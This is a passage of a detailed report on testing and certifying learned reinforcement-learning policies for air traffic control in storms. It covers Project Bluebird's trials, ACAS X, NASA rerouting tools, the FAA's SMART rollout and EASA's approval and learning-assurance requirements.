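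### No published grade for a learned policy, and no storms

By January 2026, Bluebird researchers had developed five mature agents, at least one using reinforcement learning. But both rounds of exams in 2025 tested only the rules-based and optimisation-based agents, and the project doesn't appear to have published a grade for a reinforcement learning agent since. The published results for its reinforcement learning agent come from much simpler tasks, with one or two aircraft in an artificial sector. Kent and colleagues also planned to put their own rules-based agent through the course but had no grades to report.

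*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a hypothetical case for teaching people how to build a safety argument, so it isn't evidence that any learned agent has passed the course. It describes an agent that takes the course and then recommends instructions to a controller in a London sector.

Project Bluebird has announced an open competition for agents and has open-source training environments in *Bluebird Gymnasium*, but neither gives an agent a course grade. Carvell and colleagues planned to release an open training sector and exercises of similar quality to the confidential ones, which would let other teams run comparable assessments.

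The published list of what Machine Basic Training covers doesn't include storm avoidance. It also omits or simplifies several tasks that become harder in storms:

| Task | How the assessment treats it | What happens in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the radio | Several instructions can go out at once | Many pilots call at the same time |
| Answering pilots' requests | Outside the assessment | Pilots ask to deviate around cells |
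| Resolving conflicts with neighbouring sectors | Outside the assessment | Diverted aircraft cross boundaries in unplanned places |
| Allowing for wind | Partly covered, and a team can switch wind off | Wind can change sharply near cells |

An agent could therefore pass the exam and still be unprepared for storms. Cannon told CANSO that the team was adding weather simulations to see how an agent copes with bad conditions, but no exam results with storms have followed. A storm exam could use the same hidden exercises, written reports and assessor. Experienced controllers should take it too, so that instructors know what good performance looks like in those storms.

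### Bluebird's planned trial on live traffic

Simulated exams don't show how an agent would handle live traffic. In a shadow trial, a system receives live data and produces instructions that nobody carries out, so researchers can test it on real situations without putting anyone at risk. Karp and Iannotta described Project Bluebird's plan for such a trial in the magazine *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025. In 2026, an agent would receive the live positions of aircraft over England and Wales, along with other information available to controllers, and give instructions to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers, who had not yet chosen the agent, would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

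The data would flow only from the operations room to the researchers, so nothing the agent did could reach a controller or a pilot. NATS expected to have the equipment in place by Easter 2025. Pepper and colleagues report that the twin can now receive live data.

Preparatory trials had already used recorded traffic. An agent controlled a sector between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above it, which let them respond when the agent sent them an aircraft early or at an unexpected level. The controllers then commented on the agent's performance, and the Alan Turing Institute called the results promising. The controllers also found faults in the digital twin, such as aircraft entering from unrealistic places and a sector with the wrong shape.

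It isn't clear whether the live trial took place. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), published in March, describes the project and two awards it had won but doesn't mention a live trial. As of early December 2026, the partners don't appear to have published results from one. Cannon mentions an agent's "live trial" in the CANSO interview, but he means the exam at the training college.

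### When the live picture stops matching the policy's choices

The simplest shadow trial gives the policy the live traffic picture and records its instructions. In an invented example, aircraft A is flying east at 450 knots, and aircraft B is crossing its path at the same level. At 14:00, the policy would turn A 20 degrees right to pass behind B. The controller instead leaves A on course and tells B to climb.

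If A had followed the policy's instruction, it would have been 13 miles from its real position by 14:05. The live data show A and B safely apart, but only because the controller had B climb. The data also can't show any problem the turn would have caused. Suppose aircraft C is flying alongside A at the same speed and level, 14 miles to the south. Unless the policy turned A back, the turn would have brought it within 5 miles of C in less than four minutes, but in the real traffic they stay 14 miles apart.

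The policy also keeps receiving the position of an aircraft that hasn't turned, so it may repeat the instruction or order a sharper turn. After 14:00, many of its recorded instructions are responses to a situation it wouldn't have created, so their total would be a poor measure of how it would control traffic.

Project Bluebird avoids part of this problem because its twin simulates each aircraft after it enters the policy's sector. The copy of A can therefore turn right, and the policy then has to deal with C. But a simulated pilot flies A, and aircraft outside the sector still can't react to the turn. Aircraft enter the sector as they do in real traffic, but much of what happens afterwards is simulated.

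Storms are a partial exception, because they develop the same way whatever the policy does. If the policy would have sent A south, later radar pictures show whether a storm cell was on that route. A shadow trial can therefore test a policy's routes against real storms more convincingly than it can test separation between aircraft. It still can't show whether A's pilot would have accepted the turn.

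| Question | Can a shadow trial answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the policy keep up with live data, including late or missing radar reports? | Yes |
| Is its first instruction in each situation reasonable? | Yes, if experienced controllers judge it |
| How accurate are the storm forecasts it receives? | Yes |
| Would its route have entered a storm? | Mostly, although part of the aircraft's path is simulated |
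| How many instructions would it give to each aircraft? | Only by simulating the aircraft's response |
| Would aircraft have lost separation later? | Only by simulating what happens next |
| Would pilots and neighbouring controllers have accepted its plan? | No |

A team can limit the mismatch by restarting from the live picture every ten minutes and judging only what the policy does within each interval. For one sector, this gives 4,320 intervals in a 30-day month. But if storms occur on only four of those days, the trial covers four days of storm weather, however many intervals it has, and a winter trial might cover none.

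The team also shouldn't treat agreement with the controller as a safety score, because two good controllers may resolve the same conflict differently. Even the Bluebird instructors agreed only moderately with each other when they graded the same runs. A fairer method is to show experienced controllers both solutions, without revealing which came from the policy, and ask them to judge each one.

### Giving controllers storm nowcasts

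The Amsterdam exercise tested storm information with controllers but did not include a learned policy. The Austrian and Croatian air traffic control providers ran it with DLR and NLR, the German and Dutch aerospace research centres. Stojnić, who led the exercise, described it to the SESAR Joint Undertaking.

The weather data came from two nowcast systems: CONVOY, developed by Austro Control, and Cb-global, developed by DLR and the company WxFUSION. The exercise represented each storm as an "adverse weather area", a flat outline with a cloud-top height.

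The team added these areas to the conflict-detection tool and made them available to both the executive controller and the planner. In principle, the planner could then see that a flight's route would cross a storm before agreeing how the aircraft would enter the sector. The researchers wanted to know how this affected safety, the controllers' workload and their awareness of the traffic situation.

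Controllers responded favourably in questionnaires and discussion, and Stojnić expects the change to let them reroute flights earlier, which would make traffic safer and cheaper to handle. But the preliminary results include no figures for workload, losses of separation or how early controllers acted, and controllers can like a tool that doesn't improve their decisions. The team hoped to test the idea later in complex, heavy traffic, so the favourable responses may come from easier conditions.

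Stojnić describes the areas as no-fly zones, but some pilots cross weather that others avoid, and a nowcast may put the outline several miles from the storm. A controller who relies on the outline could reroute a flight unnecessarily, or leave another on a path that its pilot will soon refuse. A further test could compare a simple outline with one that shows the forecast's uncertainty.

The same kind of exercise could provide the human comparison missing from Pang and colleagues' study. Controllers would handle traffic in a set of simulated storms twice, once with outlines from the policy's nowcasts on their screens and once without. If the policy did better than controllers without the outlines but worse than controllers with them, its apparent advantage would come from better weather information, which controllers could be given without handing any decisions to a policy.

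## Tools that have moved from simulation to real flights

No learned policy controls airliners, so the most direct evidence on whether simulation results hold in real airspace comes from the four related tools below, which began in simulation and reached real flights. None of them has replaced human controllers in keeping airliners separated.

| Tool | What it chooses | How its designers produced it | Storms | Use on real flights |
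|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Climbs and descents shortly before a possible collision | Calculation from a probability model | No | Flight tests from 2013, industry standard in 2018 |
| NASA's rerouting tools | New routes, which people approve or refuse | Automated route planning and forecasts, some of them learned | Yes | Trials with airlines since 2012 |
| Policy by Osipychev and colleagues | Turns and speed changes | Reinforcement learning | No | Demonstration on one aircraft in 2021 |
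| SMART | Changes to routes and schedules, which people approve or refuse | Not published | Yes | Since September 2026 |

### ACAS X and its model of encounters

ACAS X, the software that Lee and colleagues stress-tested, is a last defence for aircraft that have already lost separation. The FAA sponsored it to replace TCAS, the system most airliners carry, whose rules engineers wrote and revised by hand. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did much of the design.

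The designers started from a Markov decision process, as researchers do in reinforcement learning. The state includes the height difference between two aircraft, their climb rates, the time until they are close horizontally and any order already in force. A near mid-air collision carries a very large penalty, and an alert carries a small one. But this problem is small enough to solve without trial and error. A computer works backwards from the closest approach and calculates the lowest expected penalty J for every state s:

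J(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)]

Here, a is an action, C is its immediate penalty, and P is the probability of each next state s′. The result is a large table. In flight, the equipment estimates the current state and uses the table to find the action with the lowest expected penalty.

In a hypothetical example, the penalty is 10,000 points for a near mid-air collision and 10 for an alert. Another aircraft is climbing towards yours and may level off in the next few seconds.

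- **Alert now:** a 0.01% risk of a near mid-air collision remains, so the expected penalty is 10 + 1 = 11.
- **Wait:** if the other aircraft levels off, there is no penalty. If it keeps climbing, a later alert leaves a 0.05% risk, so the penalty is 10 + 5 = 15.

If the other aircraft has a 20% chance of continuing to climb, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, so the equipment should wait. At 90%, the expected penalty rises to 13.5 points, and the equipment should alert now.

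If the designers assumed 20% when the real figure was 90%, the equipment would wait. The expected penalty would be only 23% higher (13.5 instead of 11), even though the risk of a near mid-air collision would be 4.5 times as high (0.045% instead of 0.01%).

The designers calculated the table using a fairly simple model of random accelerations. They then tested the table on more detailed encounter models that Lincoln Laboratory had built from US radar recordings. Testing on different models made it less likely that the table would score well only because of a quirk in the model used to calculate it. The designers also adjusted the penalties repeatedly, because some alerts that looked worthwhile in the calculation would have been a nuisance to pilots and controllers.

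In simulation, ACAS X reduced both collision risk and unnecessary alerts compared with TCAS. Engineers usually express the safety benefit of such equipment as a risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the equipment) ÷ P(near mid-air collision without it)

The ratio between two simulated collision rates can hold in real airspace even if the rates themselves don't. Suppose a simulator produces 20 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters without the equipment and 2 with it, a ratio of 0.1. If real encounters are twice as dangerous in both cases, the rates become 40 and 4, and the ratio is still 0.1.

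The ratio will not hold if the simulator leaves out something that affects only equipped aircraft. If pilots ignore one order in five, and ignoring an order is as dangerous as having no equipment, the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. The equipment would then prevent 72% of near mid-air collisions instead of 90%.

The FAA began flight tests in 2013. Such tests can check whether the equipment tracks other aircraft, coordinates with the systems on board them and gives the orders the simulation predicted. They can't measure collision risk, because crews fly planned encounters at a safe distance. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a joint standard in 2018.

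Data from real flights can show how often a collision avoidance system issues alerts much sooner than they can show whether it reduces collisions. An airliner's system issues an instruction to climb or descend very roughly once in 1,000 flight hours, and less often on long flights. A hundred airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce up to about 300 instructions a year, enough to see whether many are unnecessary. Near mid-air collisions are far rarer, so the evidence for the predicted safety benefit still comes mainly from simulation.

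A simulation in which every pilot obeys the collision avoidance equipment would not have produced the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both aircraft carried TCAS, an older collision avoidance system. A controller told one crew to descend while TCAS was instructing it to climb. The crew followed the controller, the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS instructed, and 71 people died.

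A risk ratio applies only to encounters in which the collision avoidance equipment is allowed to act. In January 2025, an airliner and a military helicopter collided about 300 feet up near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. TCAS gives no climb or descend orders below about 1,000 feet. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act* (2026), a bill that followed the collision, has sections on upgrading collision avoidance equipment and on the altitude below which the airliner version of ACAS X withholds alerts.

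ACAS X is mathematically similar to a learned storm policy, but its task is far smaller. A table covering five variables with 20 possible values each has 3.2 million entries. A table for eight aircraft, each with two position coordinates and a heading, would need 20²⁴ entries, or more than 10³¹, even without variables for storms. Researchers therefore use neural networks for storm policies, but they can't check every output as they could with a table.

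### NASA's storm rerouting tools

Dynamic Weather Routes dealt with storms directly. Airlines often plan a wide detour before departure, and by the time the aircraft gets there the storm may have moved or weakened. NASA began testing a tool for finding shorter routes with American Airlines in Fort Worth in 2012. It worked as follows:

1. Every 12 seconds, the program updated the predicted paths of flights already in the air.
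2. It looked for a simple change of route that would save at least five minutes while avoiding forecast storms. It used CWAM to estimate which weather pilots would refuse to enter.
3. Airline staff checked the proposal against other traffic, congestion and the weather, and could change it.
4. If they liked it, the dispatcher, who follows the flight from the ground, sent it to the crew. The crew then had to ask the controller for the new route.

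The program's predicted saving could disappear at any step after the second. The dispatcher might want a wider margin around the storm, the crew might see new cells on the aircraft's radar, or the controller might need the airspace for other traffic. A simulation that assumes everyone accepts the proposal measures the most the tool could save.

Even an accepted proposal may save less time than predicted, because controllers often give shortcuts without any tool. If the program predicts a saving of 8 minutes compared with the planned route, but the controller would soon have offered a shortcut that saved 3 minutes, the tool has saved only 5. Nobody can observe the flight that would have happened without the proposal, so savings on real flights are partly estimates too.

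A later NASA tool reroutes departing flights when bad weather or congestion limits their usual routes. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* describes four years of live use with the FAA and three major airlines in northern Texas and Houston. Airlines and controllers used to negotiate these changes by voice, one flight at a time. The tool finds flights that could be rerouted, shows both sides the same information and handles the messages between them.

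NASA reports that each rerouted flight saved close to one hour of delay across all the airports in the area. Most of that saving probably came from shorter delays for other flights. Suppose 20 aircraft are waiting to use one departure route and can leave 3 minutes apart. Sending the first by another route lets the other 19 each leave 3 minutes earlier, which saves 57 minutes in total.

The tool identified 3,870 candidates at Houston in the 2025 financial year, and airlines approved 62%, or about 2,400. NASA gives no reasons for the roughly 1,470 refusals. Some alternative routes may have needed more fuel than the aircraft was carrying, and some may have saved too little time to justify the change.

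Approval probably didn't always lead to a reroute. If all 2,400 approved candidates had saved nearly an hour each, Houston alone would have saved more than 2,000 hours in a year. But NASA projects that the ten largest terminal areas combined would save only about 1,800 hours a year. Many approved flights may have kept their original routes, or Houston's reroutes may have saved much less than an hour each. The projection is also for net delay, so it may subtract the extra flying time. Without the number of flights rerouted, the approval rate can't be used to estimate the savings reliably.

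The tool also uses machine learning to predict which runway a flight will use and when it will leave. Its runway predictions were more than 90% accurate, and its departure time predictions were better than those of the FAA's existing system at every airport NASA evaluated. The runway figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if 80% of flights leave from one runway, a program that always predicts that runway is right 80% of the time.

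These results show that learned predictions can work well with live data in bad weather. They are weaker evidence for a learned policy. Researchers can check a prediction soon afterwards, when the aircraft takes off, but they can't check a turn recommended in a shadow trial in the same way, because nobody flies it.

### A learned policy on a Cessna Caravan

Of the four tools, the policy by Osipychev and colleagues is closest to a learned storm policy in its training. They trained it with reinforcement learning for 100 million steps, or about a million encounters and three years of simulated time. The policy could turn and change speed to avoid one other aircraft.

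They trained it in what they call a surrogate, a simple two-dimensional simulator with tighter limits than the real aircraft has. The simulated aircraft could not turn as quickly or slow down as sharply as the Caravan can. Its minimum speed was 50 metres per second, although the Caravan can fly at 31.

The radius of a turn is speed divided by turn rate in radians per second. At 100 metres per second (194 knots), the radius is about 1,900 metres for a turn of 3 degrees per second and about 1,150 metres at the Caravan's limit of 5 degrees per second. If the aircraft starts a planned turn slightly late, its autopilot can therefore turn more tightly to get back to the path.

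But the surrogate was conservative only about how the policy's own aircraft moves. In other respects it was easier than real flying, because the other aircraft never changed course and the policy knew the exact position and speed of both aircraft. A storm simulator could have the same weakness if it limited aircraft to gentle turns but gave the policy perfect forecasts.

The team demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna 208 Caravan in 2021 at Grant County International Airport near Moses Lake, Washington. The demonstration shows that engineers can connect a learned policy to a real aircraft through its existing autopilot, but it provides little evidence about how often the policy succeeds in flight. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper and don't report here how many encounters the Caravan flew or how far it stayed from the other aircraft.

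The paper describes four experiments on how closely an aircraft followed its planned path. The other aircraft crossed from the left or right, approached head-on, or flew in the same direction. In all four, the aircraft's own controller corrected for differences between the surrogate and the vehicle. The paper doesn't make clear whether these experiments took place in flight or in the detailed simulator.

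The policy failed in 2% of simulated encounters, generally because the two aircraft started too close together to avoid a conflict. The team would need about 150 independent encounters in flight without a failure to show that the real failure rate is below 2%. Osipychev and colleagues consider the simulated failure rate relatively high and write that the system needs a safety layer on top.

The paper describes a monitor that compares the aircraft's movement with the plan. If the difference grows too large, the monitor can trigger a new plan or switch to a backup. The system plans a path in less than 60 milliseconds, so replanning is practical. A storm policy would also need to replan when a storm moves into the planned path, which a monitor that checked only the aircraft's position would miss. Each plan covers 400 seconds, in which an airliner at 400 knots flies about 44 nautical miles and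 a storm moving at 30 knots travels more than 3.

### How SMART works in storms

SMART has had the largest rollout of the four tools, but it is a planning tool and does the least tactical work. Its developer, Air Space Intelligence, first built Flyways, a tool for airline dispatchers. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reports that Alaska Airlines began using Flyways in 2021 and that Delta and United later became customers. Flyways suggests more efficient routes, and the dispatcher decides whether to use them.

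According to Rose, Alaska estimates that Flyways saves about a million gallons of fuel and tens of thousands of flying hours a year. These figures are inconsistent, because even regional jets burn several hundred gallons an hour, so a million gallons corresponds to a few thousand flying hours at most. The hours may cover several years or include something other than flying time. The airline says its dispatchers were sceptical at first but quickly changed their minds when they saw the results.

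In June 2026, the FAA chose the company for two connected products, which the agency describes in *MODERN SKIES* (2026). Flow Management Data and Services will be the main system at the FAA's command center. SMART is an add-on that coordinates schedules and routes before departure. The FAA attributes the most specific storm function, "highly localized flight reroutes around severe weather", to the main system rather than to SMART.

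SMART predicts where bad weather will reduce capacity and which flights will be affected. According to General Aviation News' *FAA Launches New AI Air Traffic Control Tool* (2026), it uses 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to help people plan hours, days or weeks ahead. Nobody can forecast where a single storm cell will be that far ahead, so its early recommendations must rely on broader forecasts of weather and capacity. The system updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change during the day, according to the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*.

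According to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026), FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the command center in Virginia, which passes them to local facilities. Managers there can accept or decline them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### The first results and the missing tests

The FAA began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. On 10 November it announced SMART's first results and an expansion to all 22 en route centers. Ryan reports that 180 flights had taken new routes with SMART's help, saving an average of 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each.

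That adds up to 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons saved in 50 days, from fewer than four rerouted flights a day. The reported results don't include how many recommendations people declined, how the FAA calculated the savings or whether the reroutes delayed other flights. If managers accepted only the most promising recommendations, the rest would probably have saved less on average.

The results also provide little evidence about thunderstorms, because SMART started at the end of September and storms around Washington are most common in summer. The FAA has not reported separate results for days with severe weather.

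Lawmakers had asked for this kind of evidence in a letter of 9 October released by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports. They asked which AI models SMART uses, how the FAA tested them and how well they perform in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the FAA had completed its formal safety review and what would count as success in the planned 90-day evaluation.

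The lawmakers understood that those 90 days would come before any nationwide rollout. The 90 days, counted from the launch, end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Ryan reports that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. The FAA may have done tests that it hasn't published, but outsiders can't compare SMART's predicted savings with its actual savings or judge how it would behave when its data are wrong.

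### What supporters and critics say

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Reuters he expects SMART to be "transformational", in remarks carried by The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. He argues that better tools will lead to better decisions. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's prediction that SMART will cut delays, reduce stress on controllers and lower travel prices. The first results support a small saving in flying time on selected flights, but they don't test the other predictions.

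The controllers' union supported the general idea before the launch. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes the union's president, Nick Daniels, who said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" and that the country lacked a system to help manage the airspace before the day begins. He spoke five months before controllers had any experience of SMART in use, so his remarks don't show whether the launch went well.

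On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, a member of Congress whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the FAA to suspend it. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), a statement from his office, he said he had learned that controllers had not helped design the system or received training on it. He wanted feedback from controllers and independently verified stress testing before the FAA used it again. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that by 2 October a conversation with Bedford had eased some of Beyer's worries.

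Airlines' reactions to SMART have been mixed. When the FAA announced the contract in June, the head of their trade body, Airlines for America, called SMART "an encouraging step forward", but the lawmakers' letter cites airline industry officials who did not think it was ready to transform flight operations immediately. Other critics told NPR that SMART won't solve bigger problems in air traffic control (Rose, 2026, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*).

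The FAA's main safety argument, that controllers still separate aircraft, is strong. If a poor recommendation from SMART put two aircraft on a collision course, a controller would still have a chance to intervene. But such a recommendation could also send too many flights into one sector, leaving the controllers there with more conflicts to resolve and less time for each. The lawmakers also point to research showing that people rely too much on automated recommendations, especially when overworked. Counting how often sectors receive more traffic than planned would help show whether either problem is occurring.

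Summer 2027 will be the first thunderstorm season with SMART available nationwide, and the FAA could use it to run an experiment. On each day with storms in the forecast, the FAA could decide at random whether to show managers SMART's recommendations or only record them. Comparing the two groups of days would show how much SMART changes delays and sector overloads. Randomising whole days across the country would be better than randomising individual centers, because a reroute in one center changes the traffic in the next. Controllers would separate aircraft as usual every day. A tactical policy would be much harder to test this way, because it would be doing the controllers' job on the days it was in use.

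## What regulators require before a learned system is used

European, US and British rules don't forbid learned policies in air traffic control, but as of December 2026 no regulator there has an established method for approving one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) each have binding rules that apply to any new equipment or procedure. The documents specific to AI are mostly guidance, proposals or drafts. They include an unfinished industry standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and its American partner SAE International calls ARP6983.

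| Document | Status in December 2026 | Treatment of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2023/1768 on ground equipment | Binding | Not specific to any technology |
| EU Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic services | Binding | Not specific to any technology |
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Binding, but reaches air traffic control through aviation rules | Included as a kind of AI |
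| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Left out |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Included |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Left out of the guidance it builds on |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | Left for a second issue |
| FAA Safety Management System Manual | Binding on the FAA's air traffic staff | Not specific to any technology |
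| FAA AI safety roadmap | Policy | No approval method |
| UK version of Regulation 2017/373 | Binding | Not specific to any technology |
| CAA strategy on AI | Policy | No approval method |

### Two approvals under European law

A European provider would need approval both for the policy as a piece of equipment and for the change it makes to the service.

Regulation 2023/1768 sorts ground equipment by function. EASA must certify equipment that helps controllers keep aircraft apart, and equipment that carries messages between controllers and pilots. For radars, navigation beacons and similar equipment, an approved design organisation can declare that the design complies. Most other equipment, including flow management tools, needs only a statement of compliance, which the service provider can issue. A policy that recommends headings around storms would very probably need a certificate, even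 if a controller approved every heading, because its purpose is to keep aircraft apart. A planning tool like SMART would probably need only the statement.

EASA publishes detailed specifications for all three routes. In December 2025 it proposed an update to these specifications, in a separate task from its work on AI, and took comments until March 2026.

Regulation 2017/373 covers the whole change to the service, including people and procedures as well as equipment. The provider must notify its national authority, identify the hazards, set safety criteria, analyse the risks and decide what to monitor afterwards. If the authority chooses to review the change, the provider can't put it into service until the authority approves it. A certificate for the software therefore wouldn't be enough for Maastricht, for example, to use it with its own sectors, traffic and staff.

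Under the regulation, the safety criteria must normally predict that the service will be at least as safe after the change as before. A provider may express these criteria through a measure related to risk, such as losses of separation. This is more practical than showing that the collision rate is below the target level of safety, but it is still demanding.

If controllers at one centre lose separation twice per 100,000 flight hours in storms, then by the rule of three, 150,000 flight hours without a loss would show that the policy's rate is no higher. But a policy exactly as safe as the controllers would average three losses in that time, and would have only about a 5% chance of having none. The provider would therefore need either a policy that is clearly safer than its controllers or a longer test that allows for some losses. It would also need an accurate count of its controllers' losses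 in storms.

### Why tracing code to requirements fails for a network

To certify conventional software, engineers break down what the system must do into smaller requirements, write code for each one, and record the links between the requirements and the code. Reviewers follow the links down to check that the code meets every requirement, and back up to find code that no requirement explains. Engineers must also show that their tests ran the code, and the rules are stricter for software whose failure could do more harm.

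Suppose a tool must never recommend a turn that would bring an aircraft within 5 miles of another at the same level. In a conventional tool, perhaps 50 lines of code would predict the closest approach and reject any turn that breaks this rule. A reviewer can read those lines and test them at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 miles.

A small neural network with 40 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and one output has 76,545 fitted numbers. Each hidden layer calculates

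h = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the layer's input and W and b are tables of fitted numbers. The code for this may be only 20 lines long, and all of it traces neatly to the requirement "run the network". But no line and no single number corresponds to the 5-mile rule. The rule may hold because of how thousands of the numbers combine, or it may hold only in the situations that someone happened to test.

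Measuring code coverage doesn't help either, because a single traffic situation runs all 20 lines. One test can therefore reach full coverage while checking only one recommendation.

It is also harder to correct one behavior of a learned system without affecting others. If a conventional tool mishandles a storm near a sector boundary, an engineer can change the boundary code and repeat the tests that depend on it. Retraining a network on the same case may alter most of its 76,545 parameters, including those that determine what it does far from any boundary, so the team has to test the whole policy again.

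In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee writing the new standard similarly explains that people can't directly understand a complex trained model, and that the model's low-level design doesn't trace directly to the functions the system needs. The committee had already reviewed the existing standards, in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, to establish why engineers can't rely on them for AI.

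Conventional methods still work for the parts of the system that are not learned. Engineers can trace and test the code that reads radar data, converts knots to metres per second and delivers an answer on time. A rules-based agent such as Project Bluebird's Hawk could in principle go through the whole conventional process, which gives it a practical advantage over a learned policy that performs equally well.

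### EASA's levels from assistance to advanced automation

EASA's guidance on AI depends first on how much the system does without a person. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The storm examples below are illustrations.

| Level | What the system does | Storm example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Removes false echoes from archived radar pictures |
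| 1 | Helps a person obtain information, analyse it or decide | Suggests a heading that the controller can give or ignore |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Sends the heading unless the controller stops it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Controls a sector at night with nobody watching each instruction |

The examples for Levels 1 and 2 could use the same network, and in moderate traffic they might produce the same instructions. But when the controller is too busy to read a suggestion at Level 1, it has no effect, whereas at Level 2 the aircraft turns anyway.

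Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, is the latest final version and covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Neither version is law, but they show applicants what EASA is likely to ask for, and EASA uses them as a basis for later rules.

### Learning assurance and simulated data

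EASA's substitute for tracing behaviour to code is learning assurance, which is evidence about the data, the training process and the trained model. For a storm policy, the main steps would be:

1. Define the policy's task and its operating domain, including the traffic, storms and equipment failures it must handle.
2. Turn these into requirements for the data and the model, such as a maximum rate of storm incursions at each traffic level.
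3. Collect or generate the data, and check that they are correct, complete and representative of the operating domain.
4. Train the policy and record every setting, so that someone else could repeat the training.
5. Test it on situations kept out of training, and check that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the instructions.
6. Install it on the operational computers and check that it still gives the same instructions.
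7. Have someone independent of the developers verify the data and the learning process, then check the finished system against the original requirements.

EASA draws the development process for learned systems as a W instead of the V that engineers use for conventional systems. The extra strokes represent the work on data and training before the system is installed.

Installation needs its own check because rounding can change a decision. If the network scores a left turn at 0.5001 and a right turn at 0.4999, slightly less precise arithmetic on the operational computer could give the right turn the higher score.

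The steps best fit supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers. A team can keep 10,000 labelled radar images out of training and count how many the network gets wrong. A storm policy's decisions have no single correct answer, because several headings may be safe and the quality of each depends on what happens next. The policy also has no fixed set of training data, because the simulator produces new situations as the policy acts, and a retrained policy will encounter different ones.

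For reinforcement learning, the requirement for representative data therefore means that the simulator must be representative. The comparisons of storm cells, pilot delays and descent times described earlier are the right kind of evidence, but EASA has not published a figure for how closely simulated and real values must match. A regulator would have to judge, for example, whether the London digital twin's 31.8-second difference in descent times matters for a policy that only turns aircraft in level flight.

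EASA also requires evidence that testing has covered the whole operating domain. It suggests, as one approach, dividing the domain into boxes and checking each one. Suppose a team describes storm encounters by eight conditions, such as traffic density, storm speed and forecast error, and divides each into five ranges. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 boxes. One half-hour run in each box would take about 3,900 machine-hours if the simulator ran at 50 times real time. To show that the policy fails in less than 5% of runs in every box, the team would need 59 runs without a failure in each, or about 230,000 machine-hours, which a thousand machines could finish in ten days.

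The computing is feasible, but the method depends on which eight conditions are chosen. If none of them describes pilots who refuse an instruction, the team can test every combination of conditions and still have no evidence about refusals. Many combinations may also describe weather that never occurs, and two very different storms may fall under the same combination.

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes MLEAP, a two-year project that EASA commissioned to research some of these problems. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. They studied how to judge whether data are complete and representative, how well models handle unseen data, and how robust the models are. One result, which EASA describes as a grid for choosing methods to check the data, helps an applicant decide what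 to measure but not what result is good enough.

A team that generates test storms with a neural network may have to assure that network too. EASA's September paper recommends qualifying an AI-based tool when an approved organisation relies on its output in safety-related work without fully and independently verifying that output. A generative nowcasting model used to produce test storms for certification could fall into this category. Replaying recorded storms would avoid the problem, but the team would have fewer storms to test with.

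### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. It applies to air traffic control mostly indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. An air traffic provider would then follow the aviation rules, and EASA and the national authorities would check that it does.

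EASA published its first proposal for such rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that could later extend to aviation domains beyond those in Article 108. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and AI that learns from data. EASA based the rulemaking task on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper, which has no guidance for reinforcement learning, so a storm policy trained that way would fit the proposal poorly even if it only advised controllers.

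AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as the first of two stages. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to each part of aviation, but doesn't appear to have published it by early December. The list of rules that the task may affect includes the regulations on ground equipment, air traffic services and controllers' licences, so the binding requirements could change.

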